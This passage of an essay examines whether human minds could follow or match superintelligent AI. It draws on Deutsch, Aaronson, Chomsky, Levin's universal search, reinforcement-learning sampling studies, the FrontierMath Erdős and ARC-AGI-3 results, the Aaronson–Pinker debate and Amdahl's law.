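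The harder case is someone who has had years of good teaching, wants to learn, and still can't follow a proof. Deutsch can say that the person doesn't want it enough or lacks an idea the proof depends on. Sometimes that will be true, but if he says it every time, no human failure could count against his view.

Aaronson draws the threshold differently. In *The Singularity Is Far*, he gave some weight to the *Doomsday argument*, according to which it would be surprising to find ourselves so near the beginning if humanity were going to last for billions of years in enormous numbers. The argument depends on who counts as one of us. Aaronson told the commenter Michael Vassar that future minds might run a million times faster than his own, but that the Church–Turing thesis made it hard for him to put them in a different class.

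Vassar objected that a class of "Church-Turing complete observers" would split the human species, excluding many people while including brains the size of Jupiter. He asked whether Aaronson thought that most people were like dogs, and that he himself was like a Jupiter brain, because he knew some mathematics that they didn't. Aaronson joked that he felt his brain expand to the size of Jupiter when he learned the union bound, a simple inequality in probability theory.

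The answer to this objection depends on how much help we allow. If people have crossed the threshold only when they can already carry out any program on paper, then infants and adults who never learned to read are excluded. If it is enough that someone could train them to do it, nearly everyone qualifies, but Salamon's mice may qualify too. Aaronson's remark about feeding in programs suggests a standard between these, the ability to learn to follow an unfamiliar list of rules from an ordinary explanation. Most adults meet it regardless of how much mathematics they know, and mice don't. This standard puts the threshold roughly where Aaronson wants it, but no theorem requires it to be there.

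### Does memory set a limit?

Even people clearly above the threshold have finite memories, so some explanations might be too big for anyone to hold in mind. Notebooks and computers remove this limit for calculation, but only partly for understanding. A mathematician can look up a lemma she has forgotten, but to see how it bears on the next step, she has to hold both in mind.

Brain implants might one day enlarge what people can hold in mind. *The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence*, a short critique of Deutsch, says that such radical changes would create a different kind of intelligence and would not show that humans are universal. This seems too strict, at least if the changes came gradually. Adults can think about things that were far beyond them at the age of five, and we don't usually say that a different person replaced the child. But a five-year-old could not understand semiconductor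 physics just by hearing it explained more slowly. If people needed similar growth to follow an AI, they would have the potential to understand it but could not do so as they are now.

### Concepts that might be closed to us

More memory would not help if the brain's fixed structure rules some ideas out. The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguishes *problems*, which human minds are equipped to solve, from *mysteries*, which they are not. He points out that rats can learn complicated mazes but not one whose solution depends on prime numbers, and he expects people to have similar limits. Children can learn a language from patchy evidence because their brains are prepared for languages of a certain form, but a structure that makes some ideas easy to grasp is likely to prevent us from grasping others.

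The philosopher Colin McGinn calls a mind *cognitively closed* to something if its ways of forming concepts can never allow it to understand that thing. His main example is the link between the brain and consciousness. We know our experiences only through introspection and neurons only through observation, and McGinn argued that neither method can lead us to the property that connects them. He thought this property was entirely natural and that a differently built mind might find it obvious.

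Deutsch told Patel that no experiment could refute his view that all interesting problems are soluble. He defended it by arguing that every particular claim of insolubility so far is a bad explanation. Anyone who says something is impossible should explain why, as mathematicians can for statements that no procedure can decide. Even a proven limit might not prevent understanding. If the laws of physics contained a function that nobody could evaluate, physicists could call it *f*(*x*) and study its properties, though they could not make some predictions.

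That is a fair demand, but McGinn at least tries to meet it. His argument is weakest where it assumes that introspection and observation limit which concepts we can form. Physicists came up with fields and quarks by guessing, and tested the guesses afterwards. They also learned to use quantum theory and curved space, which both clash badly with everyday intuition.

Chomsky reads that history differently. He says that Newton's contemporaries found it absurd for gravity to act across empty space, and that scientists never made the idea intuitive. They gave up on an intelligible world and settled for intelligible theories about it. We have no clear example of a subject that humans can't understand if grasping a theory counts as understanding. But if understanding requires more than that, people may have reached one of their limits in the seventeenth century.

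### Could there be another threshold above ours?

Even if humans made a jump that no other animal has made, it might not have been the last one. By analogy, the ten digits are a universal system only for whole numbers. We can write any whole number with them, but we can't write a half without new notation, and no finite string of digits gives the square root of 2 exactly. Someone who used the digits only to count sheep might not notice these limits and might think the system complete.

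Deutsch could reply that people noticed the gap and filled it, as he would expect of universal explainers. He could add that anything beyond our present ideas that affects us should leave an unexplained pattern that we could start working on. It's a good reply, but it assumes that we would recognise the pattern as a puzzle. A dog hears the radio every day and shows no sign of finding it mysterious. Noticing that something needs explaining may take an ability that we would gain only by crossing the next threshold.

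Computer scientists have better grounds for thinking that no buildable machine can compute more than a universal Turing machine, since very different definitions of computation agree on what is computable. For explanation, we have only one species as an example. In The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, Deutsch asks how we know that people are general intelligences and answers, "By telling their story," but a species one threshold below the top could tell a similar story.

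If a mind seemed to be above ours, we could test whether it was only faster by having people study one of its theories. If it were only faster, they should make some progress, however slowly, and pass it on to their students. If generations of able, well-taught people made none, a further threshold would start to look likely, although progress too slow to notice could look the same for a long time.

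## Could an ordinary mind with enough time find what a genius finds?

People who study an existing theory have to understand it but don't have to discover it. Even if people could follow everything a superintelligence wrote, they might never have come up with it themselves, however much time they had.

### Finney's test and Bostrom's programmer

In June 1996, Hal Finney, a programmer known for his work on encryption, took part in a debate about whether a normal person could ever reach a genius's insights. He argued that an average person would never come up with general relativity or quantum mechanics, no matter how long or hard they thought. Bostrom quotes Finney's recollection of the debate in the 1997 exchange about genius dogs.

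Finney also proposed giving an average person some hard problems from the tests of Mensa, a society for people with high IQs, with no time limit. He worried that it would be hard to prevent cheating. The test also could prove Finney wrong but never quite prove him right, because someone who has failed for a year might succeed the year after. The pattern of results would still be interesting. Time would look like a substitute for talent if people kept solving a few more problems every month, but not if they stopped making progress after the first week.

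Even a clear result on puzzles might not show much about whether an ordinary mind could have discovered general relativity. People who set puzzles make sure there is an answer, and solvers can often tell when they have found it. Einstein had to work out what the problem was, with no guarantee that it had an answer.

Bostrom replied with the hypothesis that a teacher could show a person of normal intelligence, in less than a week, how to program a computer to achieve superintelligence. The person would know the basics of a programming language and have an arbitrarily powerful computer with cameras, microphones and robot arms. Bostrom reasoned that a general recipe for intelligence might be very simple. With enough information about the Earth of four billion years ago, the programmer might simulate evolution until human geniuses appeared. Alternatively, a learning rule short enough to write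 on the back of an envelope might be sufficient, given enough hardware and unlimited interaction with the world. He thought a smart person might discover such a recipe in a few months, perhaps in an afternoon. As far as he knew, nobody had, because it would be "extremely inefficient and therefore practically useless".

Finney had also asked whether a person whose mind ran a million times faster would become a superintelligence through their own reasoning. Bostrom answered yes, provided that the person was motivated enough, didn't go mad, and had learned one of these universal recipes. The last condition changes the question, because Bostrom's person, like his poodles, would be following a recipe rather than relying on their own reasoning.

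### Searching through every program

Bostrom's message did not spell out a recipe, but the mathematician Leonid Levin had published one in 1973 for problems whose answers a computer can check. His *universal search* runs every possible program:

1. Write each program as a string of binary digits, in a code where no program is the beginning of a longer one.
2. Give each program a share of the computer's time that halves with every extra digit. A program of 10 digits gets 1/1,024 of the time, and one of 11 digits gets 1/2,048. The code ensures that the shares never add up to more than the whole.
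3. Run the programs in turns, starting with the shortest and bringing in longer ones as time goes on.
4. Whenever a program prints an answer, check it, and charge the time for checking to that program's share.
5. Stop at the first answer that passes.

Suppose a program of *L* digits would find an answer and check it in *t* steps. The search gives that program 1/2*ᴸ* of the total time, so the search ends after roughly 2*ᴸ* × *t* steps at most, even if the person running it doesn't know which program will succeed. If a 20-digit program could do the job in 1,000 steps, the search would take up to about a billion steps.

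The factor 2*ᴸ* depends on the length of the program but not on the size of the problem. If a genius has a method that takes *n*³ steps, Levin's search takes a constant times *n*³. An average programmer could learn Levin's search in an afternoon and would then have a method within a constant factor of the fastest one anyone will ever discover. So for problems with checkable answers, Finney was wrong if "no matter how long" allows any finite amount of time.

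The constant is enormous, though. A program of 1,000 binary digits is only as long as 125 characters of text, and 2¹⁰⁰⁰ is about 10³⁰¹. A computer that had done 10¹⁸ steps a second since the Big Bang would have done about 4 × 10³⁵ by now. Even if every program needed only one step, it would only have reached programs of 118 digits, or about 15 characters. A computer a million times faster would have got only two or three characters further.

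A better starting point helps far more than a faster computer. If a new programming language makes the successful program 50 binary digits shorter, the search speeds up by a factor of 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵. Concepts may help people in a similar way. A physicist who already knows the mathematics of curved space can state general relativity in a few lines, while someone without it would have to invent it first. Part of what we call genius may be a stock of concepts that makes good ideas short enough to find early in the search. An ordinary thinker's list would also include those ideas, but perhaps 10³⁰⁰ places further down.

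### When nobody can check the answer cheaply

Levin's search makes an astronomical number of checks, so each one must be quick and reliable, as it is in factoring problems. Without any check, nothing determines when the search should stop. It will print the correct theory at some point, along with a vast number of wrong ones, and the person will have to pick out the right one using the kind of judgement that the search was supposed to replace.

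An incomplete check can also mislead. In 1915 astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit was turning by about 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory predicted. General relativity gives the right figure. But a search for the first program that gave this figure would stop at one that simply prints "43", long before it reached general relativity. To exclude such programs, the searcher would need many more observations, preferably some that nobody had made yet, and more computing can't supply them.

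Mathematics only partly avoids this problem. Adamczewski and Bloom point out in *FrontierMath Erdős* that the vast majority of open problems call for a proof of a general statement. A minority ask for an object, such as a particular graph, that is hard to find but easy for a computer to check. Even then, researchers have to write the checking programs, which can go wrong. In July 2026, two problems were removed from one collection of open problems because their checkers could not detect correct solutions reliably enough.

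Adamczewski and Bloom require every solution to be a proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, so that a computer can verify each step. This makes answers to a much wider range of problems easy to check, but it can also make them far longer. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) mentions an OpenAI model's solution to a famous problem about distances between points in the plane. The ordinary proof filled 18 pages, but the Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep result that the paper could cite. In Levin's search, every extra digit of program doubles the search time, so having to supply all the background as well makes the search take much longer.

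Lean also can't check whether a problem was worth posing. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who finds that discovering the statements of crucial lemmas is often much harder than proving them. Someone patient enough to try every proof of a statement would still need to know which statement to prove.

People also need a test of success to improve. Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* reviews research on human expertise and concludes that practice without feedback can leave people repeating the same mistakes. It reproduces a list by the psychologist James Shanteau of occupations in which experts do and don't perform well. Chess masters, mathematicians and weather forecasters, who find out fairly soon whether they were right, perform well, while stock brokers, parole officers and court judges don't. An early preprint of the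 paper adds the conditions that Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein agreed on after years on opposite sides of the debate about expert intuition. Skill develops in people "of sufficient talent" when the subject has stable regularities and the feedback is quick and clear. They therefore did not think practice and feedback would turn just anyone into an expert, although they did not say how much talent is sufficient.

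### Buying quality with more tries

Researchers can run something like Finney's test on AI models by giving a weaker model as many attempts at a problem as their computing budget allows. These attempts use *test-time compute*, the computation a model uses on a problem after training. A model can also use test-time compute by reasoning longer before it answers.

If attempts are independent and each has the same probability *p* of success, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. With a 1% chance per attempt, this is 63% for a hundred attempts and 95% for three hundred. If *p* is zero, no number of attempts will help. We cannot tell from a long run of failures whether *p* is zero or merely very small, and Finney's test has the same problem.

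Much of the recent evidence comes from a dispute about *reinforcement learning*. In the form relevant here, a model tries problems with checkable answers, and training makes it more likely to repeat whatever led to correct ones. The *base model* is the same model before this training. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at mathematics, but researchers disagree about whether the trained model has new abilities or just takes less time to find solutions the base model would have found eventually.

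In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual puzzles. They counted a problem as solved if any attempt got it right. The trained models were well ahead on the first attempt, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On one set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than the trained version when each had 128 attempts.

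A correct answer to a mathematics problem can be a lucky guess, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning on some of the hardest problems the models had solved. Of 25 grade-school problems that the base model rarely got right, it had produced at least one valid line of reasoning for 24. They concluded that reinforcement learning had mostly made the model quicker to find solutions it could already produce. In one of their training runs, the average score on a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

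They admit that choosing tokens at random would eventually produce a correct solution, given an astronomical number of attempts. With 150,000 tokens to choose from, finding one particular 100-token solution this way takes about 10⁵¹⁸ attempts, whereas a base model may need a few hundred. Both numbers are finite, so by the standard of the universality argument, random choice and a trained model can find the same solutions. Most of the difference comes from the base model's original training on text, and no realistic number of random attempts could make up for the lack of it.

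### What one good try is worth

The figures in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) can be used to work out an exchange rate. Zhang, Lu and colleagues gave a small model with four billion parameters up to 256 attempts at each of 120 problems from the AIME, an American competition for strong school students. The table shows the percentage of problems it solved at least once. The last column is interpolated between their measurements.

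| Attempts | Base model | After reinforcement learning | Attempts the base model needs to match it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3% | 19.8% | 3.5 |
| 4 | 20.8% | 29.6% | 13 |
| 16 | 31.0% | 39.4% | 41 |
| 64 | 43.3% | 51.9% | 120 |
| 256 | 61.6% | 61.4% | 250 |

One attempt by the trained model does as well as three or four by the base model. By 64 attempts the ratio falls to about two, and by 256 the advantage is gone. In this case, the gain in quality was equivalent to a modest gain in speed.

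A larger base model's advantage held up better over repeated attempts. With eight billion parameters and no reinforcement learning, it solved 19.8% of the problems on one attempt, the same as the smaller trained model. With 256 attempts it solved 68.3%, while the smaller model solved about 61% with or without reinforcement learning. Researchers who allowed only one attempt per problem would have had no reason to think that the larger model could solve more problems.

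Zhang and colleagues also looked for the source of the trained model's advantage. They let the base model write the answers but used the trained model's choice wherever the two models' first choices for the next token differed. These replacements made up about 4% of the text and recovered 90.5% of the improvement on a single attempt. Most were ordinary changes of wording. The opening word "Alright" alone recovered 35% of the improvement.

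Making the base model stop and reconsider did not work. The trained model often writes "Wait" before checking a step, so Zhang and colleagues inserted the word into the base model's answers by a fixed rule. The base model's score fell from 10% to 4.5%. With another rule, all 282 answers with six or more insertions were wrong, even though the trained model uses the word about that often. Each insertion gave the base model a chance to reconsider, but often where nothing had gone wrong. This is only one crude way to make a model think more, but it suggests that knowing when to think again is part of being better at a problem.

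Other researchers only partly agree that reinforcement learning adds nothing new. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found that a small base model could solve, within 64 attempts, all 29 problems that at first only its trained version had solved. These were grade-school problems, and the paper also found that longer training produced a modest real gain in reasoning. *Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes two stages in training a trillion-parameter model. Training first extended the range of problems the model could solve, then mainly made its success within that wider range more reliable.

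Learning from a teacher can extend a model's range more clearly than reinforcement learning does. Yue and colleagues found that a model trained on a stronger model's worked solutions beat its base model at every number of attempts they tested. Reinforcement learning strengthens successful attempts, so it has nothing to work with when every attempt at a problem fails. A stronger model can supply a solution that the weaker one would hardly ever have produced. People learn from teachers too, but the average person in Finney's example has to find general relativity without anyone to explain it.

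### When more time stops helping

The benefit of longer reasoning also levels off. Tang and colleagues gave their model three settings for how long to reason. On the 2026 AIME problems, it scored 68.8% with an average of 2,353 tokens, 90.8% with 8,085 and 91.4% with 20,817. On a harder competition, going from the middle setting to the longest added about four points. Some of this flattening may come from the training, which included few very long examples for the longest setting.

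After the first stage of training, their smaller model, with about a tenth as many parameters, scored 65.3% on the same 2026 problems, while the larger one scored 84.2%. These figures don't show whether the smaller model could have caught up by thinking longer, or how much longer it would have needed.

The gains from repeated attempts can also level off. For *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, Epoch AI ran GPT-5 on a set of very hard mathematics problems 32 times. The gains shrank in a way that ruled out GPT-5 solving many more problems with another hundred attempts. Epoch AI then combined the runs of every model it had tested and estimated that together they would probably solve less than 70% of the problems. Newer models have since gone well past that 2025 ceiling, solving problems that the older models probably would not have solved with more attempts.

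An older experiment compared AI agents with human experts on RE-Bench, a set of seven research tasks in machine learning, such as making a piece of code run faster. The research organisation METR published it in November 2024. When both had two hours in total, the best agents scored four times as high as the people. With eight hours the people were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours, divided among several attempts, they scored twice as high as the best agent.

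The models in that experiment are long out of date, so the size of the human lead doesn't matter now. But the results make it hard to describe the difference between two minds with a single speed factor, because the agents were faster than people over two hours and slower over 32. The agents made quick progress and then gained little from further attempts, while the people kept improving.

### Sixty-eight open problems

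Competition problems have known solutions, and a person of ordinary ability with a good teacher can learn to solve many of them. Open research problems are closer to Finney's example. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, the mathematician Thomas Bloom chose 68 open questions that Paul Erdős had posed or helped make famous. Each was important enough that a human solution would merit a paper in a leading journal. Epoch AI then gave five AI models one attempt at each question, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours of working time.

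GPT-6 Astra, a new OpenAI model, solved two of the 68. The other four models, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5, solved none. Both of Astra's solutions took around 15 hours and cost less than $250.

A score of two against zero could easily be luck, so the repeated attempts are more informative. Adamczewski and Bloom ran Astra again on many of the problems, with larger budgets and some changes to its tools. It solved one of its two original problems in all six attempts and the other in all four. The other models had made eight attempts at those two problems in total, and all had failed. After a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom think Astra's six solutions to the first problem include three different arguments, and its four solutions to the second also include three.

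The extra attempts brought Astra's total to five problems. It solved one of the new ones twice in four attempts and each of the other two once in three. But it failed in all 172 attempts at 56 of the remaining problems. If each of those attempts had a 2% chance of success, there would be only about a 3% chance of all 172 failing. Altogether the attempts cost more than $220,000, about eleven times the roughly $20,000 spent on the original test, and produced two and a half times as many solutions.

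More tries clearly helped on the problems in the middle, but for most of the list, Astra's chance of success was either zero or too low to show up at this price. These extra attempts were not a controlled experiment, and Adamczewski and Bloom would like someone to measure systematically how the number of solutions grows with the budget. Nobody gave the weaker models hundreds of tries, so we can't say what it would cost them to match Astra's two solutions. A model that found a correct argument but couldn't write it in Lean got no credit.

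Some of the unsolved problems were later solved. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a page that tracks the benchmark, 17 of the 68 problems had solutions by 29 October. Many of the new solutions came from more than 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month. A better model, a much larger budget or both could explain the new solutions.

### The same model with a better memory

A model's results also depend on how much of its earlier thinking it can use. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions, so the player must work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for the same model.

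The difference comes from the *harness*, the software that connects the model to the games. With the Standard harness, Astra carries forward only the notes it chooses to write for itself. With the Provider Adapter, it also keeps its internal reasoning from one request to the next, and software condenses the record when it gets too long. ARC Prize tested both with six settings for how much the model reasons:

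| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| very high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the Provider Adapter harness, Astra scored 96.7% on the lowest reasoning setting, compared with 62.7% on the highest setting with the Standard harness, where it had only its notes. More reasoning did help with the Standard harness, apart from an unexpected dip at the low setting, but it didn't make up for what the model had lost between requests. The Provider Adapter also used 49% fewer tokens on the games that Astra solved with both harnesses. OpenAI had already described a similar effect in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

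Turing's clerk could stop after every step and leave a note explaining how to continue, because the rules fix everything the note has to contain. Someone exploring an unfamiliar game doesn't know in advance which details will matter. Astra's notes were precise enough to impress ARC Prize, but it still did much worse when it had to rely on them. An ordinary person who spent centuries on a problem would also have to rely on notes, and even with unlimited paper they would lose the half-formed ideas they never thought worth recording.

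These results count against treating every difference in performance as a difference in quality. A researcher who had seen only the Standard scores might have concluded that Astra lacked some ability the games required, when it mostly needed to keep its own reasoning. But speed alone doesn't explain how well it played. With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer moves than the median successful human player on 96% of the levels. Moving faster would not reduce the number of moves, but thinking more before each move or having better judgement could, and we can't tell from the move counts which it was.

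### From models to people

A person who works on one problem for a very long time has some advantages over a model that is sampled repeatedly. When a researcher samples 256 answers from a model, each one starts from the beginning and gains nothing from the other 255. People remember what they have tried, so they can prove a small lemma one year and use it the next, or give up and study another subject that turns out to help. The flattening in tests of repeated sampling may therefore understate how much extra time would help a person.

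Memory can also hold people back. Someone who has believed in the wrong approach for ten years may keep returning to it, whereas independent samples vary. In the sampling experiments, a problem counts as solved if any one of the 256 answers is right, because the researchers already have the correct answer to compare them with. A person working alone would have to recognise the right idea among the wrong ones. They could check a proof with Lean, but to test a new physical theory they might have to wait for an event such as an eclipse.

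Years of study also change a person's brain, so they are more like further training than like test-time compute. The dispute about reinforcement learning is therefore at least as relevant to people as the curves for repeated attempts. In most of the small models, practice on checkable problems made success more frequent but added little that was new, while Tang and colleagues found that a very large model did extend its range at first. We don't know which of these a sped-up human mind would resemble. People choose their own exercises and invent new concepts, which neither kind of model had to do in these experiments.

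The experiments also cover only a tiny part of the range Finney had in mind. They stop after a few hundred attempts or a few days of work, and most use problems that somebody had already solved. No one has observed what an average person, or a model, would do with ten thousand years to think about gravity.

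## How much would a human-level mind gain from running faster?

An ordinary mind might never find what a genius finds, however fast it ran, but a sped-up copy of a genius would already have the talent. In 2022 Aaronson made such a copy his main example in a debate with the psychologist Steven Pinker. The example let him describe a superintelligence without assuming that any mind could be better than the best human minds.

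### Einstein at a thousand times the speed

Pinker thinks "general intelligence" is an empty concept. He defines intelligence as the ability to use information to reach a goal in some environment, so he thinks there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments. He expects engineers to produce better and better gadgets but never an all-purpose superintelligence. In *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, Aaronson (2022) admitted that he had no definition of superintelligence either, and instead gave the example of an AI that says whatever Albert Einstein would say but thinks a thousand times faster.

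Given the physics Einstein knew in 1904, an AI that thought like Einstein at his peak but a thousand times faster would discover special relativity in a few hours and general relativity a few days later. At that speed, a year of thought takes just under nine hours, and the decade between the two theories takes less than four days. Aaronson added sped-up versions of John von Neumann, Jane Austen and Pinker himself, able to talk to one another and to thousands of copies of themselves. He thought they would soon leave people with little intellectual work except understanding and carrying out the AIs' ideas. If minds compute, simulating Einstein's brain neuron by neuron would be one way to build the Einstein AI. Aaronson did not expect engineers to do it this way, but he thought the example made the possibility of superintelligence a question of engineering.

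Pinker answered that "in many areas Einstein was no Einstein". Einstein resisted quantum mechanics, and he believed that only a world government could save humanity from destroying itself. A faster Einstein would reach the same opinions sooner, but a machine that produced general relativity in a week would be astonishing whatever its political views. Still, Bostrom's definition of superintelligence requires an advantage in almost every field, so a fast Einstein would meet it only in combination with others, such as a fast von Neumann and a fast Austen.

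Pinker next replied that searching for scientific theories a thousand times faster would make almost no difference, because the number of possible theories grows exponentially with their complexity. As in Levin's search, a thousandfold speed-up would reach theories only ten bits longer. Scientists succeed by looking in the tiny part of the space where true theories are likely to be, which depends on the quality of their thinking.

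Aaronson called this a "switcheroo". In his example, the AI already had all of Einstein's talent for finding short cuts before he sped it up. He seems right about relativity, since we know that Einstein's short cuts led there, but they might not have led to whatever came next. Aaronson accepted that a thousand more years might have given Einstein little to add to his actual work, but he considered this a radical position that needed an argument.

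In the comments, the computer scientist Ernest Davis imagined a mediocre scientist of 1910 who rejected relativity, atoms and Darwinian evolution. Speeding him up a thousandfold would probably produce thousands of mediocre papers. Yet it seems wrong to call Einstein a thousand times more intelligent than this man, whose IQ might have been just as high. Davis agreed that a fast Einstein could have written the great papers of 1905 in a day and finished general relativity within a week, but he saw no good reason to be confident about what Einstein would achieve the week after.

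In a second exchange, Pinker compared superintelligence to the powers of Superman, which anyone would recognise but no single physiology could provide. In *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, Aaronson replied that nothing in physics seems to rule out a mind that exceeds von Neumann as far as von Neumann exceeded an average person. That may be so, but it is a different claim from the one about the fast Einstein, because it concerns a better mind rather than a quicker one.

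### Seventy-six Einstein-years

*Einstein-Years*, a blog post by a theoretical physicist, treats Einstein's 76-year life as a small test of Aaronson's example of running Einstein for a thousand years. Einstein published his revolutionary papers in 1905 and completed general relativity during the following decade. He then explored what the theory could do and posed problems that deepened other people's understanding of quantum mechanics. After that he spent decades on a unified theory of physics and, as far as the physicist knows, made no useful progress.

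The physicist doesn't think that age explains this. Einstein had the right background, temperament and interests to take other people's mathematics seriously as physics, and for a while that was what progress in physics required. But each success also shaped what he wanted to work on next, and eventually this led him to a problem that his methods couldn't solve. The physicist suspects that even the greatest scientists would run out of new ideas if they had a thousand years to work.

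On this account, physics in the 1940s needed people with different backgrounds who cared about different problems, not more of Einstein's time. The physicist says that a century of work by physicists produced the Standard Model of particle physics, and that a century of work by Einstein would not have. The post nevertheless sides with Aaronson, because a machine that simulated a whole population of scientists, with new geniuses appearing over the years, could make the progress that a single copied genius could not. Such a machine would combine speed with what Bostrom calls collective superintelligence.

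One career is weak evidence, and nobody knows whether Einstein would have abandoned his unified theory after another fifty years. The comparison with the physics community also leaves out the role of experiments. During those physicist-years, experimenters built accelerators and found dozens of particles that nobody had predicted. A simulated population with no accelerators would have had the thinking time but not the discoveries that real physicists used to decide which theories to drop.

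### Speeding up the mind, the world or both

Whether extra speed helps depends partly on what else speeds up. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) imagined a virtual world populated by software copies of people. If the inhabitants and their surroundings speed up by the same factor, the inhabitants notice no change within their world, because everything around them keeps pace with their thinking. If they can observe the physical world, they see it slow down, and the people in it seem slower but no less intelligent.

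People outside the virtual world could at first record events in it and replay them in slow motion, though they would fall further and further behind. Eventually their equipment would be too slow to record what was happening. Hutter thought that outsiders might then see what looked like noise, and would no longer recognise it as the work of intelligent beings. So there could be an explosion of speed that nobody, inside or outside, experienced as an explosion of intelligence.

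If only the mind speeds up, it has more time to think about each observation but makes fewer observations per hour of thought, so its decisions are better reasoned but less well informed. The opposite happens if only the surroundings speed up. For example, someone whose slow colleagues start replying at once gets more information before each decision but has less time to digest it. Hutter expected either change to improve decisions up to a point, after which a faster mind runs out of useful things to think about its data, and a mind in faster surroundings can't process the data it receives.

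Aaronson imagined a sped-up Einstein in a comfortable simulated study who could propose experiments to human physicists, but admitted that the wait for results would be excruciating. For a mind running at a thousand times human speed, waiting an hour for a colleague's reply would feel like waiting six weeks, and a month-long experiment would seem to take 83 years. The historical Einstein waited three and a half years for the 1919 eclipse that tested general relativity, which would feel like 3,500 years to the sped-up one.

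Hutter also asked whether a program that gives exactly the same answers as another, only faster, is more intelligent. In some small worlds it seems not to be. Once a player never loses at noughts and crosses, moving faster doesn't improve its play. But many AI programs find better answers the longer they run, so a chess program with a time limit plays better on a faster computer. Hutter concluded that speed and intelligence are hard to separate clearly.

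He also considered a ceiling on intelligence like the one in Aaronson's 2008 post, which would let outsiders understand a recording if it were played in slow motion. He thought it unlikely that people are so near the ceiling. He pointed out that humans are more intelligent than dogs without being faster, and he saw no good argument that such improvements stop with humans.

### Thinking and waiting

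Pinker's last reply was that particle accelerators, space probes and clinical trials produce data only as fast as the physical world allows. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, had devoted an essay to this objection in 2008. He called the essay *Thinkism*, his word for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds progress back, and published it on his blog, The Technium. He was criticizing a scenario in which a new superintelligence takes a few hours to work out how proteins fold, orders some by email, and has a working nanodevice two days later.

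Kelly objected that nobody can find out why cells age by reading everything published about cells and thinking hard. Researchers have to do experiments, which produce contradictory results and lead to more experiments, and thinking faster doesn't speed up a cell's metabolism. Even physicists a thousand times smarter than ours couldn't learn anything new about subatomic particles without a collider.

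A fast mind might get round some of this by experimenting on a simulated cell at its own speed. But in The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, Kelly argued that a simulation can run faster than the real thing only by leaving something out. If it included every molecule, it would run more slowly than the body it represents. Researchers must also test each simplified model against reality, and those tests run only as fast as the real process. He granted that simplified models help researchers pick out the most promising paths, and that AI will speed up discovery considerably.

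Leaving things out is sometimes harmless, though. Astronomers can calculate centuries of eclipses in seconds because they can ignore almost everything about the Moon except its position, speed and mass. Nobody yet knows which details of a cell can be ignored.

The history of protein folding supports both sides. AlphaFold 2 can predict the structures of many proteins in minutes or hours, which is close to the step Kelly mocked. But its designers trained it on about 170,000 structures that laboratories had already worked out by experiment over half a century.

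A better reply to Kelly is that thought can reduce the number of experiments. Suppose that one of 1,000 compounds kills a certain bacterium, each test takes a month, and the laboratory can run only one test at a time. Testing the compounds one by one takes about 500 months on average, or 42 years. If the compounds don't interfere with each other, a researcher who thinks of mixing half of them together can learn from one test which half contains the right compound, then divide that half again. Ten tests are enough, so the answer comes in ten months, about fifty times sooner, even though each test still takes a month.

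Some fields also need few experiments. Mathematics needs almost none. Mateus Araújo argued in a comment on Aaronson's post that relativity needed few new experiments. By his account, the physics behind special relativity was in place by 1862, so a fast enough thinker could have discovered the theory 43 years early. General relativity also required the geometry of curved spaces, which mathematicians had developed without experiments, so it could have come 53 years early.

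Araújo's argument benefits from hindsight. In 1862 nobody knew to look at the conflict between Newton's mechanics and the new theory of electromagnetism, and twenty-five years passed before Michelson and Morley failed to detect the Earth's motion through the ether. Historians disagree about how much that result influenced Einstein. But if Araújo is even partly right, physicists had the data they needed some decades before anyone had the idea.

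### How much of the work is thought?

A simple formula shows how much is at stake between Kelly and his critics. Let *p* be the share of a project's time that goes on thinking, and let *s* be the factor by which thinking speeds up. The rest of the work takes as long as before. The whole project then runs faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

Running a mind faster shortens only the time it spends thinking, so the time it spends waiting for results limits the overall gain. Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law. If a 100-day project consists of 60 days of thinking and 40 days of waiting, a mind running 1,000 times faster would finish the thinking in less than an hour and a half. The waiting would still take 40 days, so the whole project would go about 2.5 times faster.

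| Share of thought (*p*) | *s* = 10 | *s* = 1,000 | *s* = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 19.6 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 9.9 | 500 | 999 |

Pinker was therefore right that making scientists a thousand times faster would not make science a thousand times faster. For the project that is 60% thought, even a tenfold speed-up achieves most of what an infinite one would. But with scientists thinking a thousand times faster, a field that is 95% thought would make a century's progress in about five years, which most people would call a large gain. The argument is largely about *p*, the share of the work that is thought. It must differ greatly between number theory and cancer research, and nobody in the debate estimated it.

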